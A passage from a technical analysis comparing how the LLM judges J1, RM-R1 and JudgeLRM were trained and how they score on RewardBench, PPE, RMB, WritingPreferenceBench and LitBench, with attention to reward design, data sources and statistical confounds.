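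When Whitehouse and colleagues added a penalty for wrong verdicts to J1, accuracy rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on JudgeBench but fell from 48.3% to 42.0% on FollowBenchEval. These small changes are probably chance variation between training runs, unless the penalty treated unreadable verdicts differently from wrong ones. Differences of a few points between judges on test sets this small therefore deserve some skepticism.

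RM-R1 prompts the ordinary models to classify each question as "chat" or "reasoning" before evaluating the responses. For a chat question, the model writes a rubric, weights each criterion, justifies its choices and then compares the responses. For a reasoning question, it solves the problem first and compares the responses with its own solution. The reward depends only on the final verdict, so training doesn't directly reward correct classification or a sensible rubric.

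### What RM-R1 practices on

The training data for RM-R1 contain far more checkable material than J1's. Adding up the published counts gives these totals:

| Type | Pairs | Share | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 47,682 | 66% | Skywork (29,682), math solutions (10,000), code (8,000) |
| Chat | 17,755 | 25% | Pairs that target length bias (8,504), HelpSteer2 (7,221), other Skywork chat (2,030) |
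| Safety | 6,709 | 9% | WildGuard, through Skywork |

Each code pair contains a working program and a copy in which a model inserted bugs, and the buggy copy is labeled worse by construction. Almost half of the chat pairs target length bias, the tendency to prefer a longer response regardless of its content. HelpSteer2, which uses human ratings, accounts for only 10% of all pairs.

RM-R1 therefore gets most of its practice on math, code and similar problems. If it becomes a better judge of advice, the cause could be the chat pairs, the imitation stage, or skills it picked up while judging solutions. The last would be a kind of transfer, but claims (a) and (b) are about transfer from solving problems rather than from judging solutions.

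### Judging a question about sickle-cell disease

Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with the medical question "symptoms of sickle-cell disease". Response A is a bare list of 11 symptoms, including jaundice, swelling of the hands and feet, and vision loss. Response B introduces the disease, explains seven symptoms, and suggests seeing a healthcare provider. Chen and colleagues compare RM-R1 with a judge that went through reinforcement learning but skipped the imitation stage.

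Both judges classify the question as chat, although the prompt assigns questions that need domain knowledge to reasoning. They then write different rubrics:

| Criterion | Judge without imitation | RM-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | none | 40% |
| Relevance | 40% | none |
| Comprehensiveness | 30% | 30% |
| Clarity and organization | 30% | 20% |
| Helpfulness | none | 10% |

The judge trained without imitation picks A, and its explanation lists A's long, tidy list as a strength. RM-R1 picks B, the labeled answer. According to its explanation, two of A's items, painful skin lesions and vision loss, are not typical of the disease, and B is more accurate, more representative, clearer and more helpful.

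Chen and colleagues present this as evidence that RM-R1 identifies the most important criterion and applies it faithfully. Accuracy is a sensible criterion for a medical answer, but RM-R1 preferred B on all four criteria, so no choice of weights could have changed its verdict. The verdict depended on its assessment of each response, which is partly wrong. Vision problems are a recognized complication of sickle-cell disease, which can damage the retina. B omits swelling of the hands and feet, a classic early sign, but lists dark patches of skin on the hands, a more doubtful symptom that RM-R1 doesn't flag.

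B may still be the better response for a worried reader, since it explains the symptoms and gives next steps. But RM-R1 chose it partly because of a medical mistake, and the reward for matching the label would have reinforced that mistake along with the rest of the judgment.

### JudgeLRM and GPT-4's scores

JudgeLRM comes from a different team, Chen and colleagues at the National University of Singapore. They started from Qwen2.5 Instruct models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and used reinforcement learning alone, with no imitation stage. The training data are the JudgeLM set, with 100,000 examples in which GPT-4 scored two responses to a question from 1 to 10. JudgeLRM also scores both responses, and its reward has four parts:

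| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Format | +1 if the reasoning and scores are in the right places; −0.5 if a score is outside the range of 1 to 10; −1 for severe errors |
| Relation | +2 if the judge and GPT-4 agree on which response is better, or that they tie; −1.5 otherwise |
| Absolute | +1 if both scores equal GPT-4's; +0.6 if the relation is right and the two scores are off by no more than 2 in total; 0 otherwise |
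| Confidence | +0.2 if the relation is right and the gap between the scores is at least as wide as GPT-4's; 0 otherwise |

The total reward is the sum of the four. Suppose GPT-4 gave the two responses 8 and 5, and the judge formats every answer correctly:

| Judge's scores | Relation | Absolute | Confidence | Total with format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 5 | +2 | +1 | +0.2 | 4.2 |
| 9 and 4 | +2 | +0.6 | +0.2 | 3.8 |
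| 7 and 6 | +2 | +0.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 9 and 2 | +2 | 0 | +0.2 | 3.2 |
| 7 and 7 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 5 and 8 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The reward depends most on whether the judge picks the same winner as GPT-4, and the other parts then reward scores close to GPT-4's. The name of the confidence part is slightly misleading, because this part rewards a wide gap between the scores without checking whether the judge is more often right when the gap is wide.

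Because of these extra parts, JudgeLRM's reward can still train the judge on easy pairs, where every verdict matches the label and J1's reward gives no training signal. For example, suppose five judgments all pick the right winner, with scores of 8 and 5, 9 and 4, 7 and 6, 6 and 5, and 9 and 2. Their rewards are 4.2, 3.8, 3.6, 3.6 and 3.2. The standard deviation is only about 0.32, so dividing by it magnifies the differences. The judgment with scores of 9 and 2 gets an advantage of −1.48, lower than the −1.22 that a wrong verdict got in the earlier example of five verdicts.

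On pairs where the judge already picks the same winner as GPT-4, training pushes it hard to reproduce GPT-4's exact scores. (This assumes that GRPO compares repeated judgments of the same pair, as it normally does. JudgeLRM's description of its groups is less clear, and also mentions grouping questions of similar difficulty or topic.) Rewarding exact scores makes guessing harder, since there are 100 possible pairs of scores and only two possible winners, but it also ties the judge more closely to GPT-4's standards.

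Those standards matter most for open-ended questions. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for help getting her ex-boyfriend back. One response politely declines to give relationship advice and suggests talking to a friend or counselor. The other mixes discouragement with advertisements for a dating site. After 500 training steps, the 3B judge gave the refusal an 8, describing it as appropriate, and the other response a 4. Most people would probably prefer the refusal, but someone who wanted advice might give that refusal a 3. Rewarding the judge for matching GPT-4's scores trains it to rate refusals as GPT-4 does, whether or not users agree.

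### The three recipes side by side

RM-R1 is the only one of the three projects to train judges from both ordinary models and models that already had reasoning training, so it provides the only direct evidence on claim (b). The comparison is imperfect because the ordinary models also learned from Claude and o3 before reinforcement learning.

| | J1 | RM-R1 | JudgeLRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 22,000 pairs: 17,000 WildChat, 5,000 MATH | About 72,000 pairs: 66% reasoning, 25% chat, 9% safety | 100,000 examples from JudgeLM |
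| Source of labels | Constructed: answers to altered requests, wrong math answers | Mixed, including human ratings and deliberately broken code | GPT-4's scores |
| Starting models | Llama Instruct, 8B and 70B | Qwen2.5 Instruct and DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 7B to 32B | Qwen2.5 Instruct, 3B and 7B |
| Stage before reinforcement learning | None | Imitation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 (Instruct models only) | None |
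| Reward | 1 for matching the label, 0 otherwise | +1 for matching the label, −1 otherwise | Format, winner, closeness to GPT-4's scores, and width of the gap |

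## What the trained judges gain on chat and safety tests

On RewardBench, J1 and RM-R1 score much higher than the models they started from on difficult chat and on safety. Most of the difficult chat pairs test whether a response does what the user asked, and the safety pairs test whether it follows a policy, so these gains don't clearly show that reinforcement learning on preference data improves the judging of open-ended responses. On human votes, the 70B version of J1 is barely better than the model it started from, while the 8B version improves by about 4 points.

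### Scores by category

Each cell gives the starting model's score first, then the trained judge's.

| RewardBench accuracy (%) | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B → J1 8B | 92.7 → 92.9 | 46.1 → 80.3 | 64.4 → 85.6 | 74.7 → 83.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B → J1 70B | 96.9 → 96.1 | 77.4 → 90.1 | 77.6 → 91.9 | 89.6 → 94.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → RM-R1 32B | 95.8 → 95.3 | 74.3 → 83.1 | 86.8 → 91.9 | 86.3 → 95.2 |

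Scores on ordinary chat had almost no room to improve, and the two small losses there amount to about three and two of the 358 pairs. The gains on Chat Hard are far too large to be chance. The 70B J1 gets about 58 more of the 456 pairs right than Llama does.

Some of J1's gains may be slightly inflated. Whitehouse and colleagues used overall RewardBench accuracy to choose among versions of J1, which favors versions that happen to do well on it. They also took the 8B Llama's scores from an outside source instead of running it with J1's prompt. Chen and colleagues report a Safety score of 75.6 for the same Llama in their RM-R1 results. With that score as the baseline, J1's gain on Safety would be 10 points instead of 21.

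### JudgeLRM on human labels

JudgeLRM's own evaluation uses different test sets. In the table below, the first column of scores measures agreement with GPT-4, which also supplied the training labels. The other two columns measure agreement with people on PandaLM, a test set of about 1,000 pairs.

| Agreement with labels (%) | GPT-4 | People | People, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 72.3 | 68.5 | 74.3 |
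| JudgeLRM 3B | 83.7 | 77.7 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.9 | 64.0 | 74.5 |
| JudgeLRM 7B | 83.7 | 78.3 | 83.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | not reported | 78.7 | 83.5 |

The 7B judge agrees with people 14.3 points more often than its starting model does. The gain fell to 9.1 points when Chen and colleagues at the National University of Singapore excluded the pairs that people called a tie, about 10% of the test, so more than a third of the original gain came from how the two models handle ties. A 9-point gain on human labels is still substantial, and it came from training on GPT-4's scores. DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the 7B judge without any training as a judge.

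The improvement covers many kinds of request. PandaLM's prompts are modeled on popular apps, and JudgeLRM's F1 score rose by 8 to 16 points in all five groups of apps. Chen and colleagues also picked out three individual apps. The 7B judge was right on 33 of 44 prompts based on Gmail, up from 27; 21 of 35 based on the calculator site Wolfram Alpha, up from 16; and 23 of 30 based on Grammarly, up from 19. The gains on email and math are similar, although they amount to only six and five prompts.

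Many PandaLM pairs require only a rough sense of quality, because the responses come from small, older models such as LLaMA-7B and Pythia-6.9B. In one pair, the task was to write study notes on the history of the USA. The first response repeats a few vague sentences about the country's tumultuous past, and the second lists 14 dated events. All three annotators preferred the second. JudgeLRM gave the responses 2 and 9, while a judge trained by imitation gave both a 5. Detecting responses as poor as the first is useful, but most current models don't write them anymore.

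JudgeLRM does much worse in the RM-R1 paper's tables. On RewardBench, it scored 92.9% on Chat, 56.4% on Chat Hard, 78.2% on Safety and 73.6% on Reasoning. The 7B RM-R1 trained from Qwen2.5 Instruct scored 94.1%, 74.6%, 85.2% and 86.7% on the same four categories. JudgeLRM's Chat Hard score is only slightly better than chance, even though it agrees with people fairly often on PandaLM. It also scored only 59.9% on the chat part of RM-Bench. The tables don't include the model JudgeLRM started from, so they don't show whether its training helped or hurt on these tests.

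### How Chat Hard and Safety pairs were made

The 456 Chat Hard pairs, 419 of them from LLMBar, fall into these groups:

| Group | Pairs | Where the worse response comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor | 134 | It answers a similar request from the same collection |
| GPTInst | 92 | It answers a related request that GPT-4 wrote |
| GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4 wrote a flawed response on purpose |
| Manual | 46 | The researchers wrote the pair by hand |
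| Natural | 100 | It comes from an existing dataset, and the researchers checked that it is objectively worse |
| MT-Bench | 37 | It received a lower score than its rival |

The first two groups contain 226 pairs, half of the category. In these pairs, the worse response answers a different request from the user's, so spotting it takes careful reading more than taste. For example, if a user wants three questions to ask a candidate for a nursery teaching job, the worse response might be a polished guide to answering interview questions. The guide may be longer, friendlier and better organized than the other response, but it is no use to someone who is hiring.

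The labels in Safety follow from a policy. Of the 740 pairs, 490 contain a request that a model should decline, and the label favors the refusal. The other 250 contain a request that only sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, and the label favors the helpful answer. A judge that always preferred the refusal would score 66%. (The RM-R1 paper's description of RewardBench gives Safety 1,431 pairs and Reasoning 740, which appears to swap the two.)

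People disagree about what a model should refuse, so safety verdicts are not purely factual. But the benchmark is built on a single standard, and a judge scores well by applying it. That is why adding a written rubric to the prompt improved a small Qwen3 model's Safety score more than reasoning did.

### J1 practices on similar pairs

In J1's WildChat training pairs, the worse response answers an altered request. These pairs resemble those in the first two LLMBar groups, and the GPTInst pairs are made in nearly the same way. Most of J1's training therefore targets the skill that half of Chat Hard measures.

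This link is an inference from how the two sets were made. Whitehouse and colleagues explain how they built their training pairs but don't discuss how RewardBench built Chat Hard. The test is also harder than the training in one respect, because LLMBar's creators chose worse responses that look attractive, while those in J1's training pairs don't have to.

Two other judges support the inference, because both learned from altered requests and score high on Chat Hard, though their training methods differ from J1's reinforcement learning and from each other. The Self-Taught Evaluator, which Whitehouse and colleagues cite for the idea, learned by imitating its own successful judgments. In the RM-R1 tables, it scores 85.1% on Chat Hard, compared with 70.2% for Llama-3.1-70B, but only 88.4% to Llama's 86.0% on Reasoning. EvalPlanner learned from the same pairs as J1 and scores 89.5% on Chat Hard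 at 70B. At 8B, it scores 84.0%, which is higher than J1.

JudgeLRM's results fit the same explanation. It learned from ordinary responses that GPT-4 had scored, and it improved at judging the ordinary responses in PandaLM. Its training included no pairs built around an altered request, and it scores 56.4% on Chat Hard. This comparison is weaker because JudgeLRM also differs from J1 in its starting model, size and reward.

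Similar training pairs don't explain the 14.3-point gain on Safety by the 70B version of J1 as easily. J1 had no dedicated safety data, and the criterion in its prompt, which response "better follows the user's instructions", might be expected to count against a refusal. Some WildChat users make harmful requests, so the better response in some training pairs may be a refusal, which would teach J1 to accept refusals where they fit. J1 may also have picked up the usual safety norms from Llama's own training and then learned to apply them before deciding. EvalPlanner reached almost the same Safety score, 91.7%, so GRPO is not necessary for the gain.

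RM-R1's gain is easier to explain because the model trained on safety pairs and first learned to imitate Claude's safety-conscious judgments. Its Safety score rose 5.1 points, less than J1's, but started 9 points higher.

### Human votes

PPE Preference, with its human-vote labels, is a better test of open-ended judgment. The next table sets those votes beside Chat Hard and Safety.

| Accuracy (%) | Chat Hard | Safety | Human votes |
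|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.1 | 64.4 | 56.4 |
| EvalPlanner 8B | 84.0 | 83.4 | 55.5 |
| J1 8B | 80.3 | 85.6 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.4 | 77.6 | 65.9 |
| EvalPlanner 70B | 89.5 | 91.7 | 65.6 |
| J1 70B | 90.1 | 91.9 | 66.3 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 78.7 | 80.9 | 65.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.6 | 86.4 | 68.0 |

At 70B, J1 gains 12.7 points on Chat Hard and 14.3 on Safety, but only 0.4 on the 10,200 pairs labeled by votes. If J1 and Llama disagree on 30% of those pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.4-point gain runs from a loss of about 0.7 points to a gain of about 1.5. Noisy labels limit how high any judge can score on this test, but R1's score shows that at least two more points were possible.

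Whitehouse and colleagues say that J1 beats R1 on tasks that can't be verified, based on Chat Hard and Safety, where J1 leads by 6.5 and 5.5 points. But R1 leads by 1.7 points on votes, which they describe as a test of subjective preferences, and that gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Chat Hard and Safety are therefore poor substitutes for votes. GPT-4o's results also show this, since it scores only 76.1% on Chat Hard but 67.1% on votes. R1 was never trained specifically as a judge, but its lead on votes doesn't show that training on math beats training on preferences, because R1 is also a far larger model, at 671 billion parameters.

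Taking more samples helps a little. When the 70B J1 judged each pair 32 times and gave the majority verdict, its score on user votes rose to 67.0%. The version that scores each response separately reached only 65.1% when its scores were averaged over 32 attempts, below the original Llama's score from a single attempt. But with the same averaging, it scored 74.8% on pairs with checkable answers, the best result of any J1 model.

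The 8B results are more encouraging. J1 gains 3.9 points on votes, more than chance would explain. But the smaller Llama judges inconsistently, and more consistent verdicts could raise its score on votes even if it got no better at predicting what people like. The 8B J1 is only 0.9 points ahead of the 8B Llama that DeepSeek distilled from R1, and 5.6 points behind the untrained 70B Llama.

Even at 8B, better scores on Chat Hard don't guarantee better scores on votes. EvalPlanner scored 38 points higher than Llama on Chat Hard but 0.9 points lower on votes. J1 was trained on the same pairs, so its gain on votes must come from something other than the choice of data. Reinforcement learning is one possible cause, though the two projects may differ in other ways.

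The votes are an imperfect measure of taste. Some Chatbot Arena users ask about code and math, so some votes reflect which answer was right. The pairs also span more than 121 languages, and the published results don't separate them by language. If J1 improved in English but not in other languages, the overall score would understate the English gain.

RM-R1's published results don't include PPE. The nearest equivalent is RMB, the benchmark of everyday requests, where the 32B model scores 73.0% overall and GPT-4o scores 73.8%. On RewardBench, RM-R1 leads GPT-4o by 4.7 points. Its strength on RMB is in harmlessness:

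| RMB pairs, accuracy (%) | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 32B | 79.1 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 81.1 | 73.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.8 | 76.4 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 81.4 |

All three general models are better than RM-R1 at picking the more helpful response. The results table doesn't include Qwen2.5-32B, the model RM-R1 was trained from, so RM-R1 may still have improved on it.

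### Creative writing

Two benchmarks from 2025 come closer to testing taste alone. Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, introduced WritingPreferenceBench, with 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in genres that include fiction, poetry, advertising and humor. They built it in three steps:

1. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every prompt, and an automatic filter removed about 15% of them for errors or for ignoring the prompt.
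2. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 means competent but predictable and 3 means good enough to publish.
3. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators preferred the same response, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart.

The pieces are fairly long, with a median length of about 2,179 tokens in a subset of 263 pairs that *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses.

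RM-R1 achieved both the best result on this benchmark and some mediocre ones:

| Accuracy (%) | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 7B, from Qwen2.5 Instruct | 81.8 | 73.3 |
| RM-R1 7B, from distilled Qwen | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1 14B, from distilled Qwen | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-Mistral-7B (scalar) | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 68.7 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7 | 62.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.3 | 52.0 |
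| OpenAI o3 | 48.1 | 42.0 |

The 81.8% is the strongest result in favor of a trained reasoning judge on material with no right answer. Ying and colleagues conclude that judging subjective quality may require reasoning before giving a verdict. Their evidence is weak, because the other two RM-R1 models also do this and are no better in English than the scalar RM-Mistral.

The 25-point gap between the two 7B versions is more informative. The distilled version began with far more training on math and code. It judges math better on RM-Bench (83.9% to 67.0%), but it is barely better than chance at judging English creative writing. This counts against claim (b), that reasoning learned on math gives a judge a better start. However, the other version had also been trained to imitate Claude and o3 on judging, and DeepSeek built its 7B distilled model from one that already specialized in math. Either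 difference could explain much of the gap.

The 81.8% needs confirmation. The benchmark has no score for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without judge training, so the gain is unknown. The published results also don't separate the two orders of presentation, and a judge that favored one position could do well if the better response appeared there more often. The paper also shows signs of errors. Two different scalar models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, and the discussion section lists the best bilingual reward model's score as only 62.5%, which contradicts the table.

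Ying and colleagues also report that reasoning gives untrained judges no advantage, with a correlation of 0.08 between reasoning ability and accuracy. But they group two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, with the standard models, so the scores of individual judges are more useful. R1 does no better than chance in either language. On the 600 Chinese pairs, o3 is right only 42.0% of the time, which is too far below 50% to be chance. It apparently picks responses consistently for some quality that the annotators disliked.

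A judge can also spot some of the differences between the better and worse responses without much taste. The scoring guide gives a 1 to writing that follows a rigid template, such as a subheading on every paragraph, and the median worse response in the Chinese set scored a 1. In the English set, the better responses vary about three times as much in length as the worse ones, so the pairs were only loosely matched by length.

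Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) built *LitBench* from stories posted on the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts. In each of the 2,480 test pairs, the story with more upvotes is labeled as the better one. To make the votes comparable, they required an upvote difference of at least 25%, used only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later and so had less time to collect votes, and balanced the pairs so that longer stories won about half the time.

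Among untrained judges, R1 agreed with the votes on 71.0% of pairs and DeepSeek-V3 on 70.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, at 73.1%. The benchmark doesn't include J1, RM-R1 or JudgeLRM, but Fein and colleagues trained their own judges on 43,827 similar pairs. A scalar model built on an 8B Llama reached 78%, while the untrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 58.1%. A generative judge also reached about 78% when it named the better story without explanation, but only 72% when it first wrote out its reasoning, which it had learned to do by imitating GPT-4.1.

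That drop doesn't show what reinforcement learning would do, because the judge was copying the explanations of a model that scored only 70.2%. The scalar model's 20-point gain shows that a small judge can get much better at predicting human votes when its training labels come from similar votes. J1's training data contained no votes, which may be why its largest gains appeared elsewhere.

Some of what the LitBench judges learned is probably specific to Reddit. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write new stories, used the scalar model to pick the best and worst for each of 40 prompts, and showed these to 46 paid readers in the US and UK. The readers preferred the story the model picked as best 57% of the time and the one it picked as worst 41%.

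## Whether the gains come from reasoning or from preference data

The scalar judge in LitBench got 20 points better at predicting votes on stories without writing any reasoning. J1, RM-R1 and JudgeLRM learned to reason about pairs of responses, but they also learned from thousands of preference labels, and either could account for their gains. The most detailed evidence comes from RM-R1. On RewardBench, training on the labels alone produced nearly all of its improvement. Writing out reasoning mattered more on RMB, the benchmark of everyday requests. Training the model to reason before training it to judge helped with math and code, but not with chat.

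### RM-R1's two starting points

RM-R1 allows a test of claim (b) because Chen and colleagues trained judges from two kinds of starting model. Some judges started from ordinary Instruct models, which were first trained to imitate Claude and o3, and the rest started from models distilled from R1. Each cell below gives the result for the judge that started from an Instruct model, then the result for the one that started from a distilled model.

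| Accuracy (%) | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Math | 67.0 / 83.9 | 75.4 / 90.5 | 80.2 / 91.8 |
| RM-Bench, Code | 54.6 / 56.2 | 60.6 / 69.5 | 66.8 / 74.1 |
| RM-Bench, Chat | 66.6 / 64.0 | 75.6 / 71.8 | 75.3 / 74.2 |
| RM-Bench, Safety | 92.6 / 85.3 | 93.6 / 94.1 | 93.9 / 95.4 |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 74.6 / 66.2 | 80.5 / 79.4 | 83.1 / 80.3 |
| RMB, overall | 66.4 / 55.1 | 69.2 / 68.5 | 73.0 / 69.8 |

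Starting from the distilled model raises scores by 12 to 17 points in math, and by 7 to 9 points in code at the two larger sizes. On RM-Bench's chat items, it lowers scores by 1 to 4 points at all three sizes. These losses could be chance, because the chat category has only 129 prompts, each in three versions. Even if each version counts as a separate item, the margin of error for a difference between two judges is 5 or 6 points. A chat gain as large as the one in math would still have been visible.

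RMB is much larger, with 25,845 items, and the distilled start does worse there too. At 32B the gap is 3.2 points, but about four-fifths of it comes from the harmlessness items. On helpfulness, the distilled start trails by 0.9 points when the judge compares two responses and by 1.6 when it has to pick the best of several. The Instruct models had imitated Claude's safety-conscious judgments, which may explain the harmlessness gap. (The distilled start is slightly ahead on RM-Bench's safety items, though, so this explanation is uncertain.)

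### Other differences between the two starts

The two starts differ in more than reasoning training:

- **Practice at judging.** The Instruct models had seen 8,700 worked judgments before reinforcement learning, while the distilled models had seen about 800,000 responses from R1, mostly math and code.
- **Base model.** Besides the math-specialized model at 7B, DeepSeek used plain Qwen2.5 base models at 14B and 32B, which lacked the instruction tuning of the Instruct versions.
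- **Prompt.** Only the Instruct models' prompt asks for a rubric or a worked solution. The distilled models' prompt, as published, just asks for an evaluation and a verdict.
- **Amount of reinforcement learning data.** The Instruct models used about 64,000 pairs at this stage, and the distilled models used the full set of about 72,000.

The first three differences probably favor the Instruct start on chat, so they could hide a modest benefit from reasoning training. The general examples in DeepSeek's data favor the other start. The 7B comparison is the least fair because of the math-specialized base model, and it also has the largest gaps outside math. At 14B, the two starts are within about a point of each other on both Chat Hard and RMB.

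The published tables don't include results for the distilled models before they were trained as judges, so it is unclear whether preference training widened or narrowed the lead in math. A cleaner test of claim (b) would be to train a copy of one Instruct model on math with RLVR, then give the original and the copy the same judge training with the same prompt.

### Training on labels alone

Chen and colleagues also trained the 32B Qwen model to give only a verdict, using ordinary supervised learning on the labels. They compared it with judges that write out their reasoning.

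| Accuracy (%) | Writes reasoning | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B before training | yes | 85.8 | not reported | not reported |
| Labels only, 9,000 pairs | no | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 |
| Imitation of Claude and o3, 9,000 pairs | yes | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 |
| Labels only, all pairs | no | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 |
| Imitation, then labels only | no | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 |
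| RM-R1 | yes | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |

On RewardBench, RM-R1 scores 5.6 points higher than the untrained model, and training on labels alone gains 5.1 points. The half-point difference is about 15 pairs out of 3,000, which could be chance. A judge can evidently learn what RewardBench measures, including on its chat and safety items, without writing any reasoning.

RM-R1's lead over the labels-only judge grows to 3.7 points on RM-Bench. Math and code are two of that benchmark's four categories, and the comparison doesn't break the lead down by category. If the whole lead came from math and code, it would average 7.4 points across those two categories.

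The 7.1-point lead on RMB is the best evidence that reasoning helps a trained judge with everyday requests. But part of that lead may exist because training on labels alone lowers RMB scores. The labels-only judge's score fell by a point when it trained on eight times as many pairs, and the score of the judge that had imitated Claude and o3 fell from 72.0 to 65.4 after further training on labels alone.

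The table doesn't include the untrained Qwen2.5-32B's score on RMB, which would settle this. Qwen2-72B-Instruct, an older and larger model, scores 72.3 on RMB with no judge training. If Qwen2.5-32B started at a similar level, the reasoning judges mostly kept an ability the model already had, and the labels-only judges lost it.

The source of the labels may be part of the problem. About three-quarters of RM-R1's training pairs come from the Skywork dataset. Skywork's own 27B scalar model, built on Gemma 2, scores 93.8 on RewardBench but only 60.2 on RMB. In results that Whitehouse and colleagues collected, it also matches only 56.6% of the human votes in PPE. However, an 8B scalar model from Skywork scores 69.3 on RMB, so the dataset doesn't always have this effect.

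The judges that write reasoning were also trained on more informative data. A label marks which response is better, while a judgment by Claude also includes its criteria and its reading of each response. The comparison on 9,000 pairs therefore mixes the benefit of reasoning before a verdict with the benefit of learning Claude's standards. Training one model on Claude's verdicts and another on its full judgments would not fully separate the two either, because the text of the judgments contains those standards.

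Chen and colleagues give a theoretical reason for adding reinforcement learning after imitation. Suppose a judge could rely on a robust feature, such as whether a response answers the question, or a trivial one, such as whether it is longer. Let D be the cases where the two features point to different responses. Developers often keep only good examples for imitation (call them H) and discard poor ones (L). Then:

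P(D) = P(H) · P(D | H) + P(L) · P(D | L)

If the features disagree (D) more often in discarded examples than in kept ones (H), then P(D | H) is smaller than P(D). Suppose developers keep 80% of examples, and the features disagree in 5% of those and in 30% of the rest. The features then disagree in 10% of all examples, but a model that learns by imitation sees disagreement only half that often, so it has fewer chances to learn which feature matters. Reinforcement learning exposes the model to its own poor judgments as well.

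The argument is valid, but it doesn't fit RM-R1's data very well. When Claude's verdict was wrong, o3 rewrote the judgment and the pair stayed in the training set. The labels-only judge trained on every pair, so the argument doesn't explain its low RMB score either. Reinforcement learning, which used about 64,000 additional pairs, raised the RMB score by only 1.0 point over imitation alone, compared with 2.4 on RewardBench and 2.8 on RM-Bench.

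RM-R1's average score over the three benchmarks rose as its reasoning limit increased. Chen and colleagues trained and tested the 14B judge, initialized from a model distilled from R1, with limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens. The average includes math and code, where long reasoning is most likely to help. A model that learned from R1's long solutions may also run out of space at 512 tokens before it reaches a verdict.

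### Building up RM-R1 step by step

Another experiment added the parts of RM-R1's method one at a time, again with the 32B Qwen Instruct model.

| RewardBench accuracy (%) | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| … with rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
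| … and sorting into chat or reasoning | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| … and imitation first (RM-R1) | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

Reinforcement learning alone supplies 3.7 of the 5.6 points that RM-R1 gains in its average RewardBench score, and 7.2 of the 8.8 points it gains on Chat Hard. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe its effect on hard chat and reasoning as slight, and conclude that it is not enough on its own. The judge's prompt during reinforcement learning includes an instruction to compare the responses before deciding, but doesn't mention rubrics or solutions. So most of RM-R1's improvement on RewardBench doesn't depend on Claude's examples or the structured prompt.

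Ordinary chat is the exception. Reinforcement learning alone raises the number of mistakes there from about 15 to about 27 out of 358 pairs, which is probably more than chance. Adding rubrics removes about two mistakes, and sorting the questions brings them back. The imitation stage then removes about 11, which leaves RM-R1 with roughly as many mistakes as the untrained model.

It isn't clear why chat got worse. Two-thirds of the training pairs are math, code or similar problems, so the judge may have started looking for errors in responses where tone or completeness mattered more. Almost half of the chat pairs also train the judge to count length against a response, which would be a mistake whenever the longer response is better. Training may also have been unstable. Chen and colleagues found that the reward of a 14B model that skipped the imitation stage dropped sharply near the end of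 training.

The 14B model's judgments grew steadily longer during that run, whereas Qwen's got shorter when Dong and colleagues trained it on Netflix's guidelines. The training material may explain the difference, since working through a math problem probably helps a judge earn the reward more often than deliberating about a sensitive query does.

### Scalar models and human votes

A judge can learn from preference data to predict human votes without any written reasoning. The PPE results collected by Whitehouse and colleagues include two 27B reward models from DeepSeek, both listed with 237,000 preference pairs. DeepSeek-BTRM is a scalar model, while DeepSeek-GRM writes a critique before scoring the responses.

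| Accuracy (%) | Preference pairs | Human votes | Checkable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-BTRM 27B (scalar) | 237,000 | 68.3 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM 27B | 237,000 | 64.7 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM 27B, 32 samples | 237,000 | 67.2 | 63.2 |
| Armo 8B (scalar) | 1,000,000 | 60.6 | 61.2 |
| J1 8B | 22,000 | 60.3 | 59.2 |
| J1 70B | 22,000 | 66.3 | 72.9 |

The scalar DeepSeek model agrees with the votes 3.6 percentage points more often than the generative one, DeepSeek-GRM, a gap far larger than chance would explain with 10,200 pairs. It also agrees slightly more often than the full DeepSeek-R1, which scores 68.0. A model evidently doesn't need to write a critique to predict votes. However, comparing the scalar and generative models doesn't isolate the effect of the critique, because DeepSeek-GRM also trained on 1.27 million judging examples before reinforcement learning, and the two models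 produce scores differently.

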